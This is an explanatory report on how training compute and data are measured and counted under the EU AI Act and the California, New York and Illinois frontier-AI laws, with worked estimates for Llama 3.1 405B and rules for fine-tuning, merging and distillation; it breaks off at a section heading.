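# Accounting for training compute and training data in AI governance

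## What is counted, and why regulators want the count

Developers train modern AI models by running enormous numbers of calculations over vast amounts of data. The number of calculations is called training compute, and the European Union and three American states (California, New York and Illinois) use it in the tests that decide which models and companies their AI laws cover. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) discusses a broader measure, an international registry of AI chips, which would track who has the capacity to train large models. Such rules need a count that one party can make and another can check. Accounting for training compute and training data means producing these counts, updating them as models and companies change, and recording enough detail for an outsider to check them.

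### The units

An AI model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, arranged in a fixed structure. To train it, a developer feeds data through the structure while a program repeatedly adjusts the parameters to improve the outputs. For text, the unit of data is the token, a word or a piece of a word. In the first stage, pre-training, the model learns to predict large amounts of data. In post-training, the developer shapes the model's skills and behaviour, for example through fine-tuning (further training on a smaller, chosen set of examples) or reinforcement learning, where the model attempts tasks and the program rewards good results. Running the model to produce outputs is called inference. Inference uses the same kind of chips as training, and engineers count it in the same unit, so interpreting a figure for "compute" requires knowing which activities it includes.

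Compute is counted in FLOP, or floating-point operations. Each is a single arithmetic step, such as a multiplication, on numbers that may have a fractional part. The speed of a chip or a cluster of chips is measured in FLOP/s, or operations per second. A legal limit in FLOP therefore applies to the amount of computation done, while a limit in FLOP/s applies to the speed of the hardware held. US Executive Order 14110 of 2023, since revoked, contained both kinds of limit.

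*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024), a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, gives a small worked example. Nvidia's A100, an older AI chip, has a rated speed of 312 trillion FLOP/s in a number format common in AI work. At that speed, one chip would perform about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week, which has 604,800 seconds. A thousand chips would perform 1.9 × 10^23 FLOP in a week, which is above the lower of the EU's two thresholds. Ten thousand would take a little over a year to reach the American figure of 10^26. Real training runs achieve only part of a chip's rated speed, so they need more chips or more weeks to reach the same total.

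One can also estimate the total from the model's size and the amount of training data. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), which interpret the EU's AI Act, note that training compute is typically proportional to the number of parameters multiplied by the number of training examples, so doubling both roughly quadruples the compute.

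### Why regulators chose compute

Regulators care about what a model can do, but capability is hard to write into a legal test. The European Commission judged it infeasible to list the abilities that would make a model "general-purpose". It chose training compute instead because this combines model size and data size in one number that companies can estimate fairly easily. The Commission called that number an imperfect proxy and kept the option to change its approach.

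Heim and Koessler make a fuller case for counting compute. They start from scaling laws, the observed pattern that models trained with more compute have lower prediction error. Lower error tends to go with greater capability, and more capable models can do more damage if misused and attract more people who rely on them. The same correlation discourages evasion, since a developer that cuts compute to stay under a limit will ordinarily get a weaker model. More compute also costs more money, so a high threshold spares universities and small firms without exempting them by name.

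A major reason regulators count compute is that developers can estimate it before training. Nobody can test the capabilities of a model that does not exist yet, but developers plan and reserve their chips before a big run begins. The European Commission relies on this advance planning when it expects a company to estimate its total training compute before pre-training starts and to notify the Commission within two weeks if the estimate reaches the higher threshold. The notification should include the estimate, to two significant figures, and a description of how the company arrived at it. A company whose estimate is below that threshold should still monitor its actual and expected compute for as long as the model is in development or use.

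Outsiders can also check part of the count. Many developers rent their chips, and Heim and Koessler point out that the suppliers could verify how much computing power a customer used without exposing the customer's proprietary details. Sastry and colleagues trace this advantage to the physical nature of hardware. Unlike data, algorithms and trained models, which are easy to copy and share, chips are tangible, and a supplier can refuse to sell them. A handful of companies control key steps in making them, and large-scale training needs thousands of them in data centres that draw a great deal of power. Sastry and colleagues also describe computing power as easy to measure, report and verify. That seems about right for the number of chips in a building and their rated speed, but more optimistic for what the chips actually did in a given month, which depends on records that the developer or its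 cloud supplier keeps.

Heim and Koessler observed in 2024 that there was no standard method for measuring training compute, but they did not think the details critical because the compute used in the largest runs was growing about fourfold a year. This reasoning is fair for a model far above or below a threshold, but when a company's total is within twenty per cent of the threshold, the choice of method may determine which duties apply.

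None of these sources treats compute as a measure of danger. Heim and Koessler want compute thresholds to serve as a first filter for which models regulators should look at, and evaluations of those models to determine the safeguards. They accept that risk estimates and capability tests are better proxies, but prefer compute for the filter because the alternatives are harder to carry out and mostly arrive later. California's legislature acknowledged a related limitation in its findings, which appear in the Emerging Technology Observatory's *California SB 53* (2025). It found that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose catastrophic risks and call for further legislation.

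### The thresholds in December 2026

The EU has two compute figures, which differ in legal standing. The lower one, 10^23 FLOP, comes from the European Commission's non-binding guidelines. They treat it as an indicative criterion for a general-purpose AI model, provided the model can also generate language, or images or video from text. Developers use roughly this much compute to train a model of one billion parameters on a large amount of data. A model trained with less compute still qualifies if it is broadly capable. A model that can only transcribe speech does not qualify, even at 10^24 FLOP.

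The higher figure, 10^25 FLOP, is in the AI Act itself. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more compute than this has capabilities matching the most advanced models and therefore carries "systemic risk". A company may contest this, but it bears the burden of proof and its duties continue in the meantime. The European Commission will consider how far the model exceeds the threshold when it weighs the company's argument. The Commission may also designate a model below the threshold, or adjust the threshold as technology changes. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, a company that modifies someone else's general-purpose model takes on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than one-third of the original model's training compute.

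These rules have applied since August 2025, though models already on the market then have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026 and postponed many of its other obligations, but Mondaq's *EU Digital Omnibus On AI Enters Into Force* reports that the timetable for the provisions on general-purpose models did not change. The Commission has been able to fine providers since 2 August 2026, as The Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) confirms.

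The American states set their compute threshold ten times higher and add a test of company size. California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026 (Davis Wright Tremaine, *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law*, 2025). It covers "frontier models", which are those trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (Orrick, *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act*, 2025). According to a California State Assembly analysis of the bill, developers that meet only the compute test must provide a high-level transparency report, while those that also have more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a full account of how they manage catastrophic risks.

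New York now uses the same pair of tests. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains that the original law defined a large developer by its compute spending. A company qualified if it spent over $100 million on compute in total and over $5 million on any one frontier model. A revenue test has replaced this one, which substantially changes the accounting. The original law would have required a company to total its compute spending beyond any one model. Now it needs an operation count for each model and a revenue figure that its finance department already has.

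The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* bill defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. A foundation model is trained on a broad dataset, designed for general output and adaptable to many distinct tasks. The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer. The law covers a developer once it has started training such a model and has used, or intends to use, that much compute. The developer is a "large frontier developer" if it and its affiliates together had gross revenues above $500 million in the preceding calendar year.

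The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* uses the same 10^26 test, list of training stages and revenue threshold. This law and New York's amended one both take effect on 1 January 2027, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). So in December 2026, California's is the only one of the three in force.

| Rule | Test | Main duties | Applies from | Source |
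|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, general-purpose model | Over 10^23 FLOP, and generates language, or images or video from text (indicative) | Technical documentation, information for companies that build on the model, copyright policy, public summary of training content | 2 August 2025 | European Commission |
| EU, systemic risk | Over 10^25 FLOP (presumption) | The duties above, plus notification, model evaluation, risk assessment and mitigation, incident reports, cybersecurity | 2 August 2025 | European Commission |
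| California | Over 10^26 operations | High-level transparency report | 1 January 2026 | California State Assembly |
| California, large developer | The same, plus revenue over $500 million | Published safety framework, transparency report for each released model | 1 January 2026 | California State Assembly |
| New York | Over 10^26 operations | Transparency report, report of critical safety incidents within 72 hours | 1 January 2027 | New York State Senate |
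| New York, large developer | The same, plus revenue over $500 million | The duties above, plus published safety framework, summaries of risk assessments, disclosure statement filed with the state | 1 January 2027 | New York State Senate |
| Illinois | Over 10^26 operations | Transparency report, report of critical safety incidents within 72 hours | 1 January 2027 | Illinois General Assembly |
| Illinois, large developer | The same, plus revenue over $500 million | The duties above, plus summaries of risk assessments; published safety framework and annual independent audit from 1 January 2028 | 1 January 2027 | Illinois General Assembly |

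A company that notifies the European Commission must give it an estimate of the model's training compute in FLOP. New York and Illinois use training compute to determine who is covered by their statutes, but a company may never disclose the figure. Both statutes list what a transparency report must contain, such as the release date, languages and intended uses, and neither list includes training compute. New York could still require the figure in its disclosure statement, since the state office that receives the statement may prescribe its contents.

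### What it means for compute or data to be left

Sastry and colleagues describe compute as an engine and data as its fuel. The comparison helps explain how training works, but it is misleading for accounting because training uses up neither compute nor data.

Chips are a stock, meaning durable equipment that an owner can count on a given day. They yield a flow of time, which accountants of compute measure in GPU-hours. One GPU-hour is one AI chip in use, or reserved for use, for one hour. A thousand chips yield 24,000 GPU-hours a day, or about 8.8 million a year. These hours cannot be stored, so if the chips stand idle for a week, 168,000 GPU-hours are lost. "Compute remaining" can therefore refer to the chips still in service after failures, sales and retirements, or to the chip time not yet committed between now and some stated date. A company can have plenty of chips in service but almost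 no uncommitted time on them.

A model's FLOP count is a running total of the computing already done on it, so it can only rise. A model that has taken 7 × 10^24 FLOP so far has 3 × 10^24 to go before it reaches the EU's higher threshold, and its developer may well plan around that margin. But the margin depends on a legal limit and doesn't measure how much more computing the developer could do.

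Data is reusable, or "non-rivalrous" in the economists' term that Sastry and colleagues apply to it. After one developer trains a model on a book, that developer and others can still use the book to train more models. A model usually learns less from a second pass over the same text than from the first, though, and after enough passes the gain becomes very small. A developer can also lose legal access to text that still exists, for instance when a licence expires.

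Training on the same data more than once increases the compute but not the number of distinct tokens. If a developer trains on one trillion distinct tokens four times, training processes four trillion tokens and takes about four times the compute of a single pass. Both token figures are correct, so a report that gives only one can mislead readers unless it says which.

Nobody can say how much compute or data is left without specifying whose it is, over what period, and for what purpose. For example, one can work out how many GPU-hours a company has free for training between January and June. One can also estimate how much text a developer may lawfully use, has not yet used, and would find good enough for pre-training. But a regulator can't learn what a particular developer is able to do from a figure for the world's remaining compute or data.

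### Three accounts

All the thresholds above depend on compute per model, which is the total FLOP used to develop one model across every stage that the relevant rule includes. The rules differ on whether some stages count.

Compute per organisation covers the chips that a company owns or rents and the GPU-hours they yield. Training is only one part of this count, which also includes inference for customers, small experiments, failed runs and idle time. No threshold now in law is based on this count, though the cost test that New York dropped came closest. Proposed chip registries or mandatory reports from cloud companies would need it. Sastry and colleagues describe both proposals, but note that they disagree considerably among themselves about which measures would be desirable.

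Data per model covers how many tokens a developer trained a model on, which sources they came from, and how many passes the training made over them. EU law already requires part of this information. The European Commission lists training data as part of the technical documentation that providers must keep for the authorities, and it also requires a public summary of the training content.

Compute and data accounts also add up differently. A GPU-hour can belong to only one workload, so a company's entries for chip time should sum to the time its chips were available, and a gap suggests an error or omission. Tokens can be reused, so if a company trains ten models on the same trillion tokens, the ten data accounts sum to ten trillion, although the company holds only one trillion.

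## Measuring the compute of one training run

The EU and American thresholds apply to a FLOP total for one model, and for most models the bulk of that total has come from a single pre-training run. Developers estimate a run's compute either from the model's size and the amount of data (a parameter-based estimate) or from the chips used and how long they ran (a hardware-based estimate). The European Commission accepts either method. The rules differ on which training stages a company must add together.

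### The parameter-based estimate

Almost all the arithmetic in a language model consists of multiplying numbers by parameters and adding up the results. When the model processes one token, each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition, so a model with N parameters performs about 2N operations per token. Engineers call this computation the forward pass, and inference consists only of forward passes.

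Training adds a backward pass, in which the program works out how to change the parameters so that the prediction error falls. For each layer of the model, it calculates how the error depends on that layer's parameters, which gives the adjustment to make. It also calculates how the error depends on the layer's inputs, so that it can repeat the process for the layer before. Each calculation takes about 2N operations over the whole model, so the backward pass costs about 4N. Both passes together cost 6N per token, and a run that processes D tokens has a training compute, C, of about

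C = 6 × N × D

The program changes the parameters only once per batch, which may hold millions of tokens, so the change itself adds almost nothing.

D is the number of tokens processed, including repeats. One of the European Commission's worked examples is an unnamed model with 2.6 billion parameters, trained on 61 billion tokens for 164 epochs. D is therefore about 10 trillion, and the formula gives about 1.5 × 10^23 FLOP. This puts the model above the EU's lower threshold, whereas counting only the 61 billion distinct tokens would give less than 10^21 FLOP and put it far below.

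The basic calculation needs only the number of parameters in use and the number of tokens processed at each stage of training. *Training Compute Thresholds - Key Considerations for the EU AI Act* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), published by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC), lists what a closer check would require: the model's detailed architecture, a diagram of how data moves through the stages, and statistics on the length of the inputs. Developers may regard much of this as a trade secret.

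### The hardware-based estimate

The second formula is

C = number of chips × peak speed × running time × utilisation

Peak speed is the manufacturer's rated FLOP/s for the number format that the run uses. Utilisation is the share of that speed the run achieves. Erben and colleagues put it at 20 to 60 per cent for language models. It is below 100 per cent because chips spend time waiting for data to move through memory and for other calculations to finish. If the number of chips changes during a run, the European Commission tells companies to apply the formula to each period and add the results. If a run uses several types of chip, the Commission tells them to use a weighted average of the peak speeds.

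Measuring a training run's compute relies on records of the type and number of chips, the hours they ran, the number format, and utilisation measured over the whole run. Logs from every chip would be unwieldy. Erben and colleagues expect a hardware failure about every half hour in a cluster of 100,000 chips, and suggest that regulators accept averages for the cluster.

Utilisation is the easiest of these inputs to get wrong. Monitoring software often reports "GPU utilisation", the share of time a chip was busy, which can be close to 100 per cent while the chip achieves 40 per cent of its peak speed. The formula uses the share of peak speed, which engineers call model FLOP utilisation. They calculate it by multiplying the tokens processed per second by the operations per token and dividing by the cluster's peak speed. NVIDIA gives an equivalent formula in its benchmarking instructions for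 Meta's Llama 3.1 405B.

The two estimates are less independent than they look because both use the operations per token from the parameter-based method. An error in that figure will affect both totals. If a developer supplies all the inputs, agreement between the totals mostly confirms that its chip hours, token count and processing speed are consistent with one another.

Some developers also save memory by discarding intermediate results and recalculating them during the backward pass. The European Commission allows companies to leave out this extra work, so a utilisation figure that includes it would produce a higher total than its guidelines require.

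### Llama 3.1 405B, counted both ways

Meta published enough about Llama 3.1 405B, its largest model of 2024, for anyone to make both estimates. The company's Llama Team, in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), reports 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion tokens of pre-training text. The parameter-based estimate is

6 × (405 × 10^9) × (15.6 × 10^12) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

which is also the team's own figure.

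For the hardware-based estimate, Meta lists 30.84 million GPU-hours on Nvidia H100 chips in the model card, a short technical description that accompanies the model. NVIDIA rates the H100 at 989 trillion FLOP/s in BF16, the 16-bit format in which the Llama Team reports its utilisation. The team achieved between 38 and 43 per cent, depending on how it configured the cluster. At 40 per cent, the estimate is

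(30.84 × 10^6 hours) × (3,600 seconds) × (989 × 10^12 FLOP/s) × 0.40 ≈ 4.4 × 10^25 FLOP

This is 16 per cent higher. The hours themselves look plausible because they amount to about 78 days on 16,384 chips, the most that the team used.

Meta gives no hardware-based total and so doesn't discuss the gap, but two corrections probably account for most of it. One is for downtime, since the Llama Team measured utilisation while the chips were training, whereas the GPU-hours probably include interruptions. During one 54-day period the team recorded 419 unexpected interruptions, or about one every three hours, but still spent more than 90 per cent of the time on useful training. Multiplying by 0.9 lowers the hardware-based estimate to about 4.0 × 10^25.

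The other correction raises the parameter-based estimate. The formula 6ND omits most of the computation used for attention, the step in which a model relates each token to others in the same input. Erben and colleagues included it in a more detailed calculation for the same model and got 4.06 × 10^25. After both corrections, the estimates are within about 3 per cent of each other.

Such close agreement is partly luck, because Meta's documents are ambiguous. The Llama Team describes training on 15.6 trillion tokens, followed by a stage with longer inputs that used about 800 billion. If those came on top of the 15.6 trillion, 6ND alone gives 4.0 × 10^25 FLOP. It is also unclear whether the GPU-hours include fine-tuning. The copy of the model card in Mozilla's *Meta Llama 3.1 405B* mentions that Meta fine-tuned and evaluated the model on its production infrastructure, but does not specify whether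 the GPU-hours cover that work. Erben and colleagues roughly estimated fine-tuning at 3.5 × 10^23 FLOP, about 1 per cent of pre-training. Meta did six rounds of post-training, and even six times that amount would add less than 6 per cent.

None of this affects the model's legal position, because on any reading its training compute is about four times the EU's higher threshold and less than half the American one.

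### How far the two methods disagree

Erben and colleagues compared the methods on 23 models, using data from Epoch AI, a research group that maintains a public database of AI models. The two estimates differed by a factor of 1.4 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.68, so for some models they probably differed by a factor of two or more. The developers of all 23 models disclosed the inputs for both formulas, which is unusual, so the result may not apply to more secretive companies.

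The study proposes that companies report both estimates and that regulators apply the threshold to the geometric mean of the two, which is the square root of their product. When the estimates differ by a factor of 1.4, the mean is 18 per cent above the lower one. For Llama 3.1 405B, the mean is 4.1 × 10^25.

The proposal is inconsistent with the study's annex, which recommends the harmonic mean instead. The two means are usually almost equal, but the choice could matter near a threshold. Suppose a company's estimates are 8.5 × 10^24 and 1.19 × 10^25. Their geometric mean is 1.006 × 10^25, just above the EU's higher threshold, but their harmonic mean is 0.992 × 10^25, just below it.

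Averaging also makes sense only if there is no reason to prefer one estimate over the other. If the hardware-based figure is too high because the chips spent a third of their time on another project, the company should subtract those hours. Averaging would leave part of the error in the total.

The European Commission's July 2025 guidelines accept a single estimate of training compute, made by any method, provided that in the company's best judgement it is accurate to within 30 per cent of the reported figure. The company should also document its method, assumptions and uncertainties. A company that reports 8 × 10^24 FLOP could therefore have used as much as 1.04 × 10^25 FLOP and still be within the margin, even though that exceeds the 10^25 threshold.

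That margin is narrower than the average gap in the JRC study. A company whose estimates differ by a factor of 1.4 will be outside the margin if it reports the lower one and the higher one is correct. It therefore needs a reason to believe the lower estimate before reporting it.

If regulators want only one method, Erben and colleagues favour the hardware-based estimate. It is simple, it works for any training technique, and it reveals less about how a developer builds its models. However, it does not separate the chips' work by activity, so if a rule excludes some activity, the developer would have to run that activity on separate chips or estimate its share by other means. A parameter-based estimate can assign operations to each stage, so it suits rules that treat stages differently.

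### Cases that need a different calculation

#### Mixture-of-experts models

A mixture-of-experts model contains many sub-networks, called experts, and sends each token through only a few of them. For such a model, N should be the number of parameters active for each token. If a model has 600 billion parameters, of which 40 billion are active, and is trained on 15 trillion tokens, using the active parameters gives 3.6 × 10^24 FLOP, below the EU's higher threshold, while using all of them gives 5.4 × 10^25, far above it. The European Commission defines the corresponding term in its formula as the total number of parameters, but offers the formula only for some "dense" models, in which every parameter is active. The hardware-based formula needs no change, because inactive experts perform no calculations.

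A developer can also freeze part of a model, so that training changes only some of its parameters. Meta did this when it trained an add-on for images without changing the language model's own parameters. Erben and colleagues count four operations per token for each frozen parameter instead of six, because the program doesn't have to calculate an adjustment for it.

#### Long inputs

The cost of attention per token grows with the length of the input. In a standard language model, each layer has about 12 × w² parameters, where w is the model's width, the count of numbers that represent each token inside the model. At two operations per parameter, the forward pass costs 24 × w² operations per token in each layer. Attention adds about 2 × w × L on average, where L is the length of the input in tokens and each token attends only to earlier ones. Dividing the second amount by the first gives the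 share that 6ND leaves out:

extra compute ≈ L ÷ (12 × w)

Llama 3.1 405B has a width of 16,384. Attention adds about 4 per cent to the compute for inputs of 8,192 tokens, the usual length in its pre-training, and about 67 per cent for inputs of 131,072 tokens. If about 5 per cent of the training used the longer inputs, as Erben and colleagues assume, attention adds about 7 per cent overall, which matches their detailed figure.

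Engineers also differ on what to count. NVIDIA's figure for the same model is about 9 per cent above 6ND at a sequence length of 8,192 tokens. Counting every pair of tokens, including pairs the model ignores because one token comes later in the text, gives roughly the same figure.

The European Commission's test for when attention compute is small enough to ignore doesn't work. A model passes if its number of parameters is much larger than one-twelfth of the input length. Any modern language model passes, since these models have billions of parameters and their inputs are rarely longer than about a million tokens. The formula above suggests that the test should use the model's width instead of its number of parameters. Llama's width is only 1.5 times one-twelfth of its longest input, so it would fail the corrected test at that length.

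#### Low-precision arithmetic

Chips work faster on numbers with fewer bits. NVIDIA rates the H100 at 989 trillion FLOP/s in the 16-bit format and 1,979 trillion in an 8-bit format. The parameter-based estimate is the same in either format, but the hardware-based estimate must use the speed for the format used in training, or it will be wrong by a factor of two. When a chip runs jobs in two formats at once, the work done in each format can't be separated in its logs. In that case, Erben and colleagues recommend using the speed for the smaller format, which may overstate the total.

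Both the study and the European Commission count every operation equally, whatever its precision. The study's reason is that a model trained in 32-bit arithmetic performs only marginally better than one trained with the same number of 16-bit operations.

Erben and colleagues are less convincing on BitNet, an experimental design that stores most parameters in a single bit and replaces most multiplications with simpler operations. They suggest that the coefficient in 6ND could fall to 0.16, a number they derive from the energy that BitNet saves. But by the study's own rule, an addition should count in full even if it uses little energy. Their other advice for such designs, to count the operations actually performed, is sounder.

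#### Reinforcement learning

The formula 6ND assumes that the model trains on every token it processes. In reinforcement learning the model must first generate outputs, at about 2N operations per token, and the program may train on only some of them. A better approximation is

C ≈ (2N × tokens generated) + (6N × tokens trained on)

The Llama Team's post-training shows how the first term can dominate, even though the team used a simpler technique than reinforcement learning. For each prompt, the current model typically generated 10 to 30 outputs, and a second model scored them to select training examples. If the team kept one output per prompt and all outputs were of similar length, generation took 20N to 60N FLOP for each token kept, compared with 6N FLOP to train on that token.

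AlphaGo Zero, which Google DeepMind trained to play the board game Go by having it play against itself, is a more extreme case. Erben and colleagues calculate that choosing each move took about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP, because the system searched through many possible continuations, and that training on the move took about 10^11 FLOP. An estimate that counted only the training step would miss more than 99 per cent of the compute.

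A hardware-based estimate automatically includes generation, but utilisation is usually lower during generation than during pre-training, so developers should measure it separately. This is becoming more important for language models. Erben and colleagues cite an estimate that post-training used about 20 per cent of the compute for R1, a reasoning model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in 2025. They say they probably would not have anticipated this a year earlier, and that companies publish too little about reinforcement learning for them to give definitive guidance.

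#### Continuous training

Some developers may keep updating a model indefinitely, in which case D has no final value and the only meaningful figure is a dated running total. If a model has taken 7 × 10^24 FLOP so far and its developer adds 2 × 10^23 a month, it will reach the EU's higher threshold in 15 months, although no single update comes close to it. Erben and colleagues suggest that such a developer should notify the regulator when it commits to a training programme that it expects will cross the threshold within a set period.

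### Estimating before the run

Both formulas also work with planned values. A developer knows the intended number of parameters and tokens, and it can forecast utilisation from test runs. The Llama Team chose the size of its model to fit a compute budget. It trained small models using between 6 × 10^18 and 10^22 FLOP each, and measured which combination of size and data gave the lowest error at each compute level. From these results, it extrapolated that a budget of 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP called for 402 billion parameters and 16.55 trillion tokens, close to what it eventually used. A developer that works this way has a good estimate of the total compute before the main run begins.

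A company has two weeks to notify the European Commission once its model meets the higher threshold or once it becomes known that the model will, whichever comes first. Erben and colleagues set out six points at which a developer might be said to know that its model will meet the threshold. They stress that the timings are approximate and vary between companies.

| Point in development | Timing | What the developer has | Confidence in the estimate |
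|---|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure planning | 3–12 months before training | Design concepts, approximate parameter count, maximum compute available | Very low |
| Architectural design | 1–3 months before | Architecture, rough parameter count, amount of data, preliminary training plan | Low |
| Scaling experiments | 2–6 weeks before | Tested architecture and training settings | Moderate |
| Resource commitment | Days to 2 weeks before | Final configuration, committed chips | High |
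| Start of training | Day 0 | First measurements of compute and utilisation | High, with direct measurement |
| End of training | Typically 2–6 months later | Final compute usage | Highest |

The study recommends notification at the resource commitment stage, when the estimate is reliable but the company has not yet used most of the compute. It is inconsistent about when this stage occurs. The table puts it at most two weeks before training, while the executive summary gives one to three weeks in one place and three to four in another.

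The table also treats all runs alike, but a developer's confidence about whether a run will cross the threshold should depend on how far the planned total is from it. A company planning a run of 4 × 10^25 FLOP could overestimate its compute by a factor of three and still cross the EU's line. It arguably knows this months ahead, when it reserves the chips. A company planning 1.1 × 10^25 may not know until training is under way. The European Commission seems to expect early notice. When the rules took effect in August 2025, it asked even companies that were only planning to train a model above the threshold to notify it within two weeks.

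Erben and colleagues want companies to include the inputs as well as the total in the notification: the chips for each stage, the expected utilisation and number format, the shortest and longest planned duration, and the assumptions behind the estimate. The company would send a fuller report after training and another once the model is final. If the final count differed from the forecast, a regulator could use those inputs to see which assumption was wrong.

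### Estimating another company's run

Most developers do not publish their training compute. Outsiders such as Epoch AI use the same two formulas and fill in missing inputs from public statements, press reports and typical values. Erben and colleagues cite a 2022 Epoch AI analysis that found the two methods usually agree, and differ by at most a factor of two, even when the estimator must guess some of the inputs. Even if they agree, both methods could be wrong in the same direction, and the error may be much larger for a model whose developer discloses almost nothing.

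GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, shows how quickly the uncertainty grows. According to a report that Erben and colleagues cite, OpenAI trained it on about 25,000 A100 chips, each with a peak speed of 312 trillion FLOP/s. An outsider who knew only this and assumed the study's typical ranges of two to four months of training at 20 to 60 per cent utilisation would get an estimate anywhere from 8 × 10^24 to 5 × 10^25 FLOP. The top of that range is six times the bottom, and the EU's higher threshold falls inside it. Reliable information about the duration or the utilisation would narrow the range considerably.

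The number of chips is also an unreliable input, because a company may not use its whole cluster for one model. Meta's Llama Team had a cluster of about 24,000 chips but used at most 16,000 to pre-train its largest model. An outsider who assumed the full cluster would have overestimated the compute by about 50%. Relying on Meta's announced purchase of 350,000 H100s would have led to an even larger overestimate.

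An outsider who knows how much electricity a run used can estimate its GPU-hours. The H100s in Meta's cluster draw up to 700 watts each, so 30.84 million GPU-hours correspond to at most about 21.6 gigawatt-hours for the chips alone. Cooling and other equipment in a data centre also use electricity, and an estimator who ignores them will count too many hours.

The remaining method is to infer compute from performance. Erben and colleagues reproduce an Epoch AI chart of 231 language models in which models trained with more compute generally have lower prediction error. An analyst can use this relationship to estimate how much compute a model with a given score would normally need. But developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less compute, so this method will overestimate the compute used by an unusually efficient developer.

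## Deciding which compute counts toward a model

Both formulas give the compute of a run, but someone must also decide which runs count toward the model. Developers often build models from other models. They may fine-tune an earlier model, start a new run from a checkpoint (a saved copy of a model's parameters), or merge several models into one, for example by averaging their parameters. In distillation, a developer trains a "student" model to imitate the outputs of a "teacher", which is usually larger. Developers also use models to generate synthetic training data for other models. Reinforcement learning often relies on auxiliary models, such as a reward model that scores outputs. Most large projects also include experiments that the developer abandons.

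Cumulative compute is the total training compute across every stage that a given rule includes. The choice of rule can change the total for one finished model by a factor of twenty.

### Where the rules draw the boundary

The European Commission uses two definitions of training compute, so a company may have two correct totals for the same model. For the 10^23 test, the company counts only compute that directly contributes to changing the model's parameters. For the 10^25 test, it counts cumulative compute, which generally means all compute that contributed or will contribute to the model's capabilities. This broader definition follows a recital (an explanatory passage) in the AI Act that gives pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning as examples.

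In a study for the JRC, Erben and colleagues propose a narrower test. A computation counts if it directly changes the final model's parameters, or if it creates inputs that are specific to that model and depend on its current state. They prefer a general test because a list of techniques would need constant revision.

In its *Issue Brief*, the Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI companies, doesn't count compute used for discarded versions of a model. It treats separately trained models as one model only if the developer combines them and then trains the result. The brief doesn't address distillation or synthetic data.

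The California, New York and Illinois statutes all count compute from the original training run and the developer's later modifications, but they don't mention teacher models, synthetic data or failed experiments.

The broadest possible boundary is the whole project, meaning every operation the developer performed in developing the model, plus the training of any other model it drew on. No law now in force uses this count, but it gives an upper limit for comparison.

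| Item | European Commission (10^25 test) | Erben and colleagues | Frontier Model Forum | California | Whole project |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning by the developer | Counts | Counts | Counts | Counts | Counts |
| Several existing models used as parts of a new one | All count | Only the largest counts | All count, if trained further together | Not addressed | All count |
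| Models merged by averaging | All count | All count, with a shared base counted once | All count, if trained further together | Not addressed | All count |
| Training the teacher | Excluded | Excluded | Not addressed | Not addressed | Counts |
| Running the teacher during distillation | Counts under the general rule | Counts | Not addressed | Not addressed | Counts |
| Generating synthetic text | Counts, unless the text is publicly accessible | Excluded if reusable | Not addressed | Not addressed | Counts |
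| Training a reward model | Excluded | Excluded, unless the two models train each other | Not addressed | Not addressed | Counts |
| Abandoned experiments | Excluded | Excluded | Excluded | Not addressed | Counts |
| Tolerance | 30% error in the estimate | Items that together make up less than 20% of the total | Approximations that together change the total by less than 5% | None stated | None |

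If a rule doesn't cover an item, a company will probably leave it out, and a regulator would struggle to show that the company was wrong.

### Reusing a model's parameters

Under all of the rules, a developer's later training of its own model adds to the total. The rules differ on how to count compute when a developer combines several models. Suppose a company has ten models, each trained with 10^25 FLOP, and uses them as the experts in a new mixture-of-experts model. Under the European Commission's approach, the new model starts with 10^26 FLOP, because the company must include the compute used to train any parameters it reuses. The Frontier Model Forum would count the same 10^26 FLOP once the company had trained the combined model further. Erben and colleagues would count only the 10^25 FLOP from the largest of the ten.

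They argue that such a combination mostly draws on abilities its parts already have, so adding up the compute would overstate what the new model can do. They acknowledge that a developer could exploit this rule to hide compute by combining one large model with many slightly smaller ones, but they have seen no evidence of this becoming common.

Adding the totals seems the safer default in the EU, because a company can contest its model's classification if the total overstates the model's abilities. If the total is too low, the regulator has to discover the model and designate it.

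When a developer merges models by averaging them, Erben and colleagues add up the models' training compute but count a shared base only once. Suppose a developer trains a base model with 8 × 10^24 FLOP, makes five copies, and trains each copy on a different specialism with another 5 × 10^23 FLOP. If it averages the five copies, the total is 1.05 × 10^25 FLOP, above the EU's higher threshold. If it uses them as experts in a larger model, only the expert with the most training compute counts, and the total before further training is 8.5 × 10^24 FLOP, below the threshold. It's hard to see why the count should differ, since the developer did the same training in both cases.

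Averaging checkpoints from a single run adds almost no compute, because the run is already in the total. Models that work side by side without joint training are counted separately, as in the Frontier Model Forum's example of a chat model and a safety filter. Erben and colleagues would also count the models in an ensemble separately, where several models answer and a program picks or routes between them, because an ensemble can rarely do anything that none of its members can.

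### Learning from a model's outputs

Distillation transfers abilities from one model to another without copying the first model's parameters. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*, written with policy writers from Google DeepMind, identifies three amounts of compute behind a distilled model: training the student, training the teacher, and running the teacher to produce the outputs that the student imitates. An early example was DistilBERT, a smaller version of the language model BERT. It kept 97 per cent of BERT's capabilities with 40 per cent fewer parameters, and its training used 3 per cent as much compute as BERT's. Meta also used a larger model, Behemoth, to train the small and medium-sized models in its Llama 4 family.

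#### The teacher's training

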